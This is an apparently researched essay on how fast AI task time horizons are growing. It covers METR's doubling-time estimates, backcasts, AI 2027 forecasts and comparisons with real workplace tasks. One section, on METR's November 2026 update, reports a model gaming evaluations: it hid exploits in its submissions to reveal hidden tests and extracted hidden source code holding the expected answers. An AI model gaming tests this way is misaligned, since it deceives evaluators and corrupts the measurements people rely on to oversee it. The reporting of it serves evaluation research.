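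A level shift could explain this. Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large step, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after Mythos Preview, fits this explanation. Anthropic placed it only about one point above the line through its models up to Opus 4.6, within the historical scatter.

METR's newer data make it less likely that there was only a single jump, with no lasting change in speed. The assessment included models that Anthropic had not released, and it dated models by when most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone fit a single step at Mythos, but the unreleased models do not, because they continued along the steeper line. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about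 1.9.

A jump combined with a smaller change of slope is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph with several alternative trend lines. For only the largest models at each time (first Opus, then Mythos), a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the points quite well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, made the slope 1.69 times as steep. On this reading, METR's single bend counts part of a one-time gain as a permanent change of speed. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

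This disagreement matters less for the coming year than the ratios suggest. METR's recent trend rises 29 points a year, and dprkay's lines for the Mythos models rise 27 to 29. The two readings differ mainly on how fast Anthropic was progressing before Mythos. Their forecasts for 2027 would differ more if Anthropic were about to make another jump like the one to Mythos, or if the next one were years away.

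METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. Benchmarks may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

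Epoch AI's public scores for the 13 record-setting reasoning models give nearly the same result. With a bend at the start of October 2025, their pace rises from 12.5 points a year to 17, a ratio of 1.36, and the squared error is 29% lower than with a single line. If the date comes from a search, a bend fitted to 13 models must cut the error by 33% to have the better BIC, so it falls narrowly short. If METR's October 2025 date counts as fixed in advance, a cut of 18% is enough, and the bend has the better BIC. METR chose that date after seeing many of the same models, so the stricter standard is probably fairer. These data make a second acceleration across the industry plausible but don't establish it.

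nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates back to 2024, offers an explanation for the difference between Anthropic and the industry. The acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up about twofold once, at different times. If the whole frontier had doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as in 2023, and it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's bend is the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later.

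Public ECI scores partly support this. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year. But if the second period ends 12 days earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, its rate falls to about 16 points a year, which would hardly count as a change of speed. Like the disputed AECI graph, the public scores don't show whether the trend sped up late or jumped once.

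The cause of the acceleration matters for the forecast because a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning would happen once, while help from AI could keep growing. METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a subjective estimate it considers substantially uncertain, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is more confident in ruling out the alternative that Anthropic began increasing its training compute faster than before. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI, so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment most relevant to whether the trend will keep steepening.

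## Running a recent trend backwards

Two lines can fit the data better than one without showing how long the faster rate has applied. *Backcasting* addresses that question by running a line fitted to later models back to an earlier date. The result can then be compared with the horizon METR measured for a model from that date:

predicted earlier horizon = later horizon / 2^(days between the models / doubling time)

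Unlike a backcast, a hold-out test, such as the one Epoch AI used to compare its eight curves, fits a trend to earlier data and checks it against later data, which is how a forecaster uses a trend. A backcast only checks whether a rate also held in the past. If horizons doubled every seven months until 2024 and every four months since, the four-month rate would fail a backcast to 2019 but still be the right one for forecasting next year. Analysts also know the early results before they backcast, so they can adjust the curve until it matches. Hold-out tests on old data partly share this weakness, but forecasts published in advance do not.

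### From Claude Opus 4.5 back to GPT-4 and GPT-2

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, 986 days after GPT-4 (14 March 2023). If horizons had doubled every 89 days, METR's rate for models since 2024, they would have doubled 11.1 times between the two releases. Dividing Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon by 2^11.1, or about 2,160, gives nine seconds for GPT-4, compared with the three and a half minutes METR measured.

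The table repeats this calculation for other models and for METR's two longer doubling times, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. It is illustrative and uses METR's TH1.1 horizons, except for GPT-2, which METR measured only on TH1.

| Model | Days before Opus 4.5 | Measured horizon (95% interval) | 89-day backcast | 131-day backcast | 196-day backcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 109 | 214 min (117–480) | 137 min | 180 min | 218 min |
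| o3 | 222 | 121 min (74–201) | 57 min | 99 min | 146 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 273 | 60 min (32–106) | 38 min | 75 min | 122 min |
| GPT-4o | 560 | 5 min (3–10) | 4 min | 17 min | 44 min |
| GPT-4 | 986 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | 9 seconds | 1.7 min | 10 min |
| GPT-2 | 2,475 | about 2 seconds | under 0.0001 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 3 seconds |

The 89-day doubling time cannot have held since March 2023. Even if Opus 4.5's true horizon were 729 minutes, the top of its interval, projecting back at that rate would give GPT-4 a horizon of only 20 seconds, below the 96 seconds at the bottom of GPT-4's interval. The 131-day doubling time cannot have held since 2019 either, because it projects a horizon for GPT-2 that is 50 times too short. The projection would still be more than five times too short if we used 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and cut GPT-2's horizon to half a second.

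The 196-day rate is harder to rule out for the period since GPT-4. Projecting backwards at this rate gives ten minutes for GPT-4, which is above its interval. But starting from 170 minutes, the bottom of Opus 4.5's interval, gives about five minutes, which is within GPT-4's interval.

The successful backcasts are weaker evidence than the failures. GPT-4 is the first point in METR's 131-day fit, and GPT-2 is the first in the 196-day fit. Least squares pulls each line towards its first point, so a close match there is partly circular. The two clear failures don't have this problem, because METR fitted the 89-day rate without GPT-4 and the 131-day rate without GPT-2.

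### The doubling time between two models

The same two horizons also give a doubling time directly, without a fitted line:

doubling time = days between the models / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 91, or 6.5 doublings, in 986 days, which is one doubling every 151 days, or five months. Using the top of Opus 4.5's interval and the bottom of GPT-4's shortens the doubling time to 112 days, and using the opposite ends lengthens it to 213 days. This range excludes the 89-day rate but includes 131 and 196 days, so it covers nearly the whole span from four to seven months.

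This range is too wide because each extreme requires two large errors in opposite directions. If the errors were independent, combining them in the usual way would give a range of 121 to 190 days. But the errors are partly shared because both models attempted the same tasks, and shared errors largely cancel when one horizon is divided by the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the range would narrow to 128 to 177 days.

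Nobody has published the actual correlation for these two models, and it may be low. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take people a few minutes, while Opus 4.5's depends on tasks that take hours, so errors in the lengths of the long tasks hardly affect GPT-4's horizon.

The choice of the two models matters as much as the errors in their horizons. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's announcement that its first measurement of Opus 4.5 was its highest published horizon to date. A record is more likely than other results to be too high by luck, though it is an obvious starting point for a backcast. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out five days before Opus 4.5, and its TH1 horizon was 173 minutes, compared with 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. Measured from GPT-4's TH1 horizon of 5.4 minutes, the doubling time is 196 days with the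 OpenAI model and 172 days with Opus 4.5.

Later revisions and releases also change the estimated doubling time. The 320-minute figure predates METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lengthen the two-point doubling time from 151 to 159 days. Replacing the endpoint with Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra puts at about 12 hours, shortens it to 138 days, with extremes of 94 and 192 days.

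Changing the earlier model makes an even larger difference. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 93 days, with a range of 71 to 137 days. If the intervals are right, that range rules out a seven-month doubling time between May 2024 and November 2025. But GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and had only a slightly longer horizon, so starting with GPT-4o leaves out a slow period. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* warns about comparisons over short periods for a similar reason. METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though the latter came out 15 months later and is obviously more capable.

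### Release dates and models that can't be retested

A doubling time also depends on which dates are used, and a company may release a model long after training it. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* discusses a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its pre-training, the long first stage of training. By early 2025, some companies were taking about a month. If the delay was seven months for GPT-4 and one month for Opus 4.5, the two models finished pre-training about six months further apart than they were released, and the two-point doubling time would be 179 days instead of 151. This adjustment is probably too large because, as titotal notes, GPT-4 probably improved during those seven months.

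When a backcast disagrees with an old measurement, the measurement may be wrong, but METR often can't repeat it. OpenAI has withdrawn the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and METR would have to change its scaffold to run GPT-2. METR can check an unexpected result for a new model with more attempts, a better scaffold or extra tasks, but the early measurements will probably keep whatever errors they have.

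GPT-4 is a particularly awkward target because its horizon lies in the flat stretch of difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a small error in a model's estimated ability can produce a large error in its horizon.

### Dating the change by where two lines meet

If a fast rate fits recent models but not older ones, it must have started at some point. One way to estimate the start date is to extend the older, slower line forwards and the recent, faster line backwards until they meet.

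From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon grew from two seconds to 210 in 1,489 days, or one doubling every 222 days. Suppose that this pace continued after GPT-4 until a sudden change, and that the faster line passes through Opus 4.5. The number of days from GPT-4 to the change is then

d = (986/T − 6.5) / (1/T − 1/222)

where T is the faster doubling time in days and 6.5 is the number of doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. For T = 131, the lines meet around the beginning of February 2024, at a horizon of just under ten minutes. For T = 89, they meet in the second half of January 2025, at 29 minutes. A faster recent rate implies a later start, because it needs less time to make up the same distance. The date is therefore a consequence of the assumed rate and can't serve as independent evidence for it.

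The date when the lines meet is also very sensitive to errors in the horizons. The closer the two rates are, the further the meeting point moves when either line shifts. A twofold error in Opus 4.5's horizon moves the date by about ten and a half months for the 131-day line and five months for the 89-day line. Across Opus 4.5's whole interval, the 131-day line could meet the slower one at any time from January 2023, before GPT-4 came out, to November 2024. The range for the 89-day line is July 2024 to June 2025. A fourfold error in GPT-2's horizon in either direction would change the slower rate enough to put the 131-day line's meeting point anywhere from October 2023 to October 2024.

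METR's results for 2024 fit neither version of this story. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the frontier would have been about 17 minutes if growth had switched to the 131-day rate in February, or about 13 minutes if the old pace had continued. METR measured five minutes. Horizons were nearly flat for a year after GPT-4 and then rose very quickly, a pattern that two lines meeting at a single point can't reproduce.

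Statistical tests have more information because they use all the models. For METR's horizons, they date the change to spring 2024 or, in Epoch AI's analysis, October 2024, between the two dates calculated here.

### How forecasters have used backcasts

titotal, a computational physicist, used a backcast to criticise AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecasters behind it, now called the AI Futures Project, published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The model assumes that AI speeds up its own development. It advances one day at a time, and each day adds more than a day's worth of progress at the 2024 pace, by an amount that grows as AI improves.

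titotal ran the same simulation with negative time steps, back to 2022. It implied that AI progress at the start of the forecast was already 66% faster than in 2022. Yet one of the forecasters had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster than it would have been without them. The forecasters had set the present speed-up to about 1.1, apparently to match that estimate. But their equation gave 2022 a speed of about 0.6 rather than 1, so the increase since then was much too large. According to titotal, making the equation match both years would have required a final speed-up of just 1.17 when superhuman coders arrive, which would almost remove the feedback from the forecast.

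Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thinks titotal goes too far in several places by demanding such a close match with past data. That objection is reasonable when a forecast assumes that something will change, but it is weaker here because the same equation produced both the past and future speeds, and its results for the past contradicted a forecaster's own estimate.

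The forecasters later fixed an error in how their model interpolated the speed-up. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about METR's result for GPT-5, one of them reported that with the fix the "backcast looks much better" but the prediction for GPT-5 was slightly worse. A result for one AI model is weak evidence either way, but GPT-5 was a fairer test than the backcast for a forecast made before its release.

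A chart published with AI 2027 left out METR's two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters told titotal that those models' horizons were too short to be meaningful, though they kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds. A later version included both models, and titotal found that they made the curve look worse. There are good reasons to distrust very short horizons, but a backcast that leaves them out doesn't test an accelerating curve on the period where it is most likely to fail.

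In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the past to filter the many possible trajectories that the AI Futures Project's newer model generates. They keep those that match estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI progress. They derive a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026 from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Trajectories that match it have a median date of February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 makes the forecasts slower, because it rules out many trajectories in which the speed-up grows quickly.

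An earlier data point helps limit how fast the speed-up could have grown. But Lifland and colleagues discarded every trajectory that didn't match the past, so the match isn't evidence that the model is right. Before the update, even their most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. The remaining trajectories were therefore unlikely under the model before the update, and they also examine whether its parameters or structure need to change.

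### Several curves through the same points

A curve that passes through every old point may still have the wrong slope today. All four curves in the table pass exactly through the measured horizons of GPT-2, GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

| Curve | Doubling time in November 2025 | Projected horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 222-day doublings until GPT-4, then 151-day | 151 days | 28 hours |
| 222-day doublings until February 2024, then 131-day | 131 days | 37 hours |
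| Each doubling takes 5.6% less time than the one before | about 125 days | 49 hours |
| 222-day doublings until January 2025, then 89-day | 89 days | 92 hours |

The three points aren't enough to prove that growth sped up. A single line from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 has a doubling time of 187 days and puts GPT-4 at eight minutes, a little above METR's interval for that model. If Opus 4.5 is placed at the bottom of its own interval, the doubling time becomes 201 days and GPT-4 comes out at just under six minutes, which is compatible with METR's measurement.

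titotal found the same problem with more of METR's data. Two accelerating curves with three parameters each fitted the historical horizons almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. In the Alignment Forum discussion of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of the original paper's authors explained that they had avoided an accelerating forecast because it would have relied heavily on prior beliefs, such as whether growth speeds up by 10% or 20% with each doubling. The three points in the example leave that choice wide open. Across GPT-4's interval alone, the reduction in doubling time that fits them ranges from about 1% to 11% per doubling.

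Curves that eventually level off have a similar problem. METR rejects a logistic trend for its horizons because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. Small differences in the data could therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

More old measurements would help reject some of these curves, but would do little to separate those that differ only in the last year or two. A backcast can show that a rate did not hold in the past. For example, it shows that doubling every 89 days does not fit the period since 2023. It can't measure the present rate, because curves with doubling times of 89 and 151 days in November 2025 can fit the same history. Models released after that date are a better test, because the two curves' projections for the following year differ by more than a factor of three.

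## Which rate later models and other measures support

METR had proposed both the seven-month and the four-month rate by March 2025. Both rates can be tested on models released since then, because METR didn't use data from those models to choose them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month earlier and had a TH1.1 horizon of 60 minutes, is a convenient starting point.

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7-month prediction | 4-month prediction | Measured on TH1.1 (95% interval) |
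|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 min | 80 min | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 102 min | 153 min | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 146 min | 284 min | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |

For all four models, the four-month prediction falls inside the interval and the seven-month prediction falls below it. A bad starting point would make every prediction wrong by the same factor, while a wrong rate would make the errors grow with time. The seven-month predictions are too low by 0.8 doublings for o3, 1.1 for both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and 2.0 for Opus 4.6. The four-month predictions are too low by 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 doublings, in the same order, with no clear trend.

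Four out of four is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the predictions start from the same measurement. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the seven-month rate would predict 5.4 hours for Opus 4.6, just inside that model's interval. The first three measurements also predate METR's March 2026 correction. Reducing only the GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 measurements by a full 20% would bring the seven-month predictions for those models inside their intervals too. All four models also set records, which biases their measured horizons upward.

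The older suite, TH1, supports the same result more weakly. On it, METR measured 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 94 for o3, 138 for GPT-5 and 289 for Opus 4.5. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the four-month rate predicts 75, 142 and 265 minutes for the three later models, and the seven-month rate predicts 66, 96 and 136. The four-month predictions are closer for all three, but the TH1 intervals are so wide that they include both predictions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an exception, with a TH1 horizon of 173 minutes, slightly nearer to the seven-month prediction of 134 than to the four-month prediction of 257.

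From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the published horizon doubled every 97 days. Using the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, the doubling time is 144 days, or 4.7 months. Using Alexander Barry's noise-corrected horizon for Opus 4.6, seven hours 38 minutes, it is 118 days. Results from models released in the year after METR proposed the two rates therefore favour a doubling time of four months or a little less.

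### METR's November 2026 update

TH1.1 could not extend this test much further, since METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours. Cheating was a second problem. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 before its release in mid-2026, and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

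METR found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. The horizon is longer if METR counts cheating runs as successes than if it counts them as failures. If newer models cheat more, this choice affects the end of the trend line more than the beginning, which changes the slope. METR also believes the prompts in its scaffold can influence how often a model cheats.

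On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published the first trend on TH2, which adds tasks of up to 200 hours, compared with a maximum of about 30 hours in TH1.1. They estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

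The interval looks narrower in months than it does as annual growth:

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | Horizon after a year, from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 months | 2.4 | 5.5 times | 218 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 403 hours |
| 2.1 months | 5.7 | 52 times | 2,100 hours |

If a model can do a week's work today, its successor a year later could do five or six weeks' work at the slow end of the range and a full year's work at the fast end.

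A seven-month doubling time and METR's long-run figure of 196 days both lie well outside the interval. The interval includes both 131 days, METR's TH1.1 estimate for models since 2023, and 89 days, its estimate for models since 2024. The new figure is therefore good evidence against the slow rate but almost no evidence on whether growth has sped up since 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as the seven months that METR originally emphasised, but close to the four months that press accounts of the update attributed to the original chart.

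The weakest part of the new suite is its task lengths. Faisal reports that most of them are estimates rather than measured times, which leaves less protection against a bias that grows with task length. But the bias would have to be large to make a seven-month doubling time look like 3.6 months. METR would have to overestimate the newest horizons, relative to the oldest, by a factor of 3.1 over one year or 9.4 over two. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with plots of how success falls with task length, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks.

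Extending the trend by eight months from a 40-hour horizon gives about 187 hours in July 2027, a little more than METR's working month of 167 hours. Using the ends of the interval for the doubling time instead gives 124 and 561 hours. This extrapolation treats the 40 hours as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

TH2 may not be able to measure a horizon that long. METR stopped trusting TH1.1's measurements at about half the length of its longest task. If the same proportion applies to TH2, its limit is about 107 hours, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach that in late April 2027.

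### How earlier forecasts have fared

In its March 2025 announcement, METR extrapolated from the long-run trend that models would be able to do month-long tasks sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The trend for 2024 and 2025 alone put the date in early 2027. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, models would need 2.1 more doublings to reach a working month. They would get there in early July 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in early February 2028 at seven months per doubling. Even the later date is before the long-run range begins. The early 2027 forecast now looks slightly too early, but it was much closer than the long-run forecast.

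Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts missed in both directions. In an August 2025 post for Redwood Research, he recalled earlier arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that month. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and no model on METR's chart passed eight hours until Opus 4.6, half a year later. By the time of the post, he expected a doubling time of about 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's original horizon, that rate gives 4.8 hours at Opus 4.6's release, just below the interval for that model's horizon. The same rate gives 7.5 hours, well inside the interval, if GPT-5's later TH1.1 horizon is the starting point.

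In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. Seven weeks later, on 5 March, she concluded that the forecast had been too low. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours with ten months left in the year, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Even with a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 12 hours in early February would grow to 35 hours by the end of the year. With a four-month doubling time, it would grow to 78 hours.

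Cotra's new guess, in March, was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Reaching 100 hours from Opus 4.6's figure requires a doubling every three and a half months. A horizon of about 40 hours in November would match the 80th percentile of the January forecast but would be less than half of the March guess. The comparison is loose because Cotra had tasks like those in TH1.1 in mind, and the November figure comes from TH2.

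Cotra also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning at such lengths. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several workers, but they can split a month-long project and nearly always split one that takes years. If long projects are just collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and horizons would rise sharply without a matching gain in skill. She thought splitting projects this way probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. A colleague proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Under either view, growth from one week to one month is not obviously the same kind of progress as growth from one hour to four.

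A LessWrong forecast from early 2026 started from a doubling time of about three and a half months. It predicted that limits on reinforcement learning would slow growth that year and that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is almost the same as the forecast's starting point, which counts against a slowdown in 2026, although a fit over a longer window can hide a slowdown in its last few months.

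A direct comparison of Opus 4.6 with the latest models is too rough to reveal a slowdown. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours by 20 November implies a doubling time of at most five and a half months, or at most four months using Barry's corrected figure for Opus 4.6. The true times are shorter because the newest models came out before METR published. METR's assessment of Anthropic points towards faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, one of its central conclusions is that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. The forecast for 2026 therefore has little support so far, and it is too early to judge the one for 2027.

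### Nine benchmarks from July 2025

All of these tests use METR's own tasks. In July 2025, METR checked whether other kinds of task show the same growth by estimating horizons from nine existing benchmarks, without running new experiments. Where results were available for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted the logistic curve as usual. Many benchmarks had only one overall score per model, which can't determine both the horizon h and the steepness β. For these, METR fixed β at about 0.6, its average on the original suite, and solved for the h that would produce the observed score. It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

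On METR's own tasks, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, β is well above 0.6, so the shortcut greatly overestimated horizons at high scores and made the trend too steep.

Doubling times ranged from about three months on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. These correspond to 16-fold and 1.5-fold growth per year. METR's software tasks were in the middle of the range, and no domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential. Performance on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight was about two years behind but improving at a similar rate.

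The agreement among the intellectual benchmarks supports a doubling time near four months for 2024 and early 2025, but it is weaker evidence for that rate in work generally. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Self-driving was the only one of METR's domains that did not rely on a benchmark, and it improved the most slowly. This is limited evidence, because it is one case and METR needed an entirely different method for it, but self-driving is the domain that most resembles work outside a test.

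METR also improvised some of the human times. METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on problems from one mathematics benchmark, and METR derived the times for the mock AIME from how long contestants should spend on each question. The estimated trend is fairly sensitive to how task lengths are distributed, so METR treats each result as noisy and relies on the overall pattern.

The method failed in some fields, because a doubling time is meaningful only where longer tasks are reliably harder for AI. A video's length hardly predicts how difficult a question about it is. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on clips of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

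### Whether two scales can share one error

Epoch AI compared trend shapes and found that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also shows faster growth since 2024. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that the ECI and the time horizon may share the same measurement artefact, which would weaken the support that two agreeing measures usually provide. Saying that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, requires an *interval scale*, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Benchmarks measure something related to capability, and the relationship may not be linear.

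A little algebra makes the problem concrete. Suppose a model's true ability is a, and the measured horizon depends on it through some rising function φ:

log₂ h = φ(a)

The slope on METR's chart is then φ′(a) multiplied by the rate at which a rises. If φ gets steeper, the horizon accelerates even if ability improves at a constant rate. The ECI has its own function, ψ. The two functions could well steepen at the same level of ability, because both measures come from success rates on tasks with checkable answers, many of them in programming and mathematics. A bend in both series is therefore weaker evidence of a real change in the rate of improvement than it would be if φ and ψ were unrelated.

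The flat stretch of difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes shows that φ can bend.

Lewis's objection has less force against the doubling time itself. The horizon is measured in hours of human work, and four hours is twice two hours, so "the horizon doubles every four months" is a well-defined claim that can be tested against later models. The objection applies to the further inference that longer horizons mean ability is improving faster. It also weakens the ECI as a check on the horizon, because an artefact shared by both measures would make them agree, and that agreement would not be evidence about ability.

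### Horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a different challenge by comparing projections based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI on real tasks. Using an 80% success rate, Naam converted ECI scores into implied time horizons, which gave 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. The central estimates for the companies' internal work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the projected horizon was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. When Naam matched the companies' own models to their ECI scores, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

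METR's November measurement suggests that the lower ratios are more realistic. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours. That is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would require a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, so much of the largest gap comes from converting ECI scores. A gap of 30-fold or more remains, and neither company's figure is close to a working day.

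Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. Faisal says the gap has roughly tripled since June. If he means the same four months, the projections must have at least tripled too, doubling every two and a half months or less. METR's central estimate is slower than that, so a tripling would overstate how far real work had fallen behind METR's trend. Four months is also a very short window, in which a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months gains only 45% on one that doubles every seven.

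Naam answers critics' objections that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of the tasks employees assign can't be completed, perhaps because the model lacks access to a file or the request makes no sense. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With β at 0.6, tasks on which it succeeds 94% of the time are only a fifth as long as those on which it succeeds 80% of the time. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would shrink by a factor of 2.2, and if more than a fifth were, there would be no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of a 33-fold gap. A constant share of them would not slow the horizon's growth, but a rising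 share would, for instance if employees gave better models vaguer and more ambitious work.

The objection about Anthropic is hard to settle because the company has not published comparable data. Naam calls that irresponsible, given Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models at the top of the ECI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, and the results did not show a large lead for Anthropic on real work.

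### A wrong rate or a narrower one

Naam's figures concern a different population of tasks from METR's, so they don't show that METR measured the wrong rate on its own tasks. Showing that would require evidence that horizons on METR's tasks grew more slowly than it reports, and the models released since March 2025 indicate the opposite. Horizons on other work can also be longer than on METR's suite. In March 2026, Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software projects, such as writing a compiler, while Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's suite.

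The time horizon on real work could be lower than on METR's tasks and still grow at the same rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the one on real work would trail by about 18 months. If it doubled only every seven months, the gap would grow to about 100-fold in a year. Two measurements a year apart, on a fixed set of workplace tasks, could distinguish these cases even if the ratio between the measurements were off by a factor of two. The figures published so far cover too short a period to do this.

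METR's own test of work that is harder to check suggests improvement but doesn't give a rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

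Moving from one grade to the next in a year is progress, but a doubling time can't be calculated from grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, and Faisal notes that the suite has few of them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

OpenAI has also reported, according to Newsroom America, that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret the gap. If it exists because companies train models more heavily on checkable work, a doubling time of about four months is accurate for programming and similar work, but the rate for choosing a research direction or judging an argument remains unknown.
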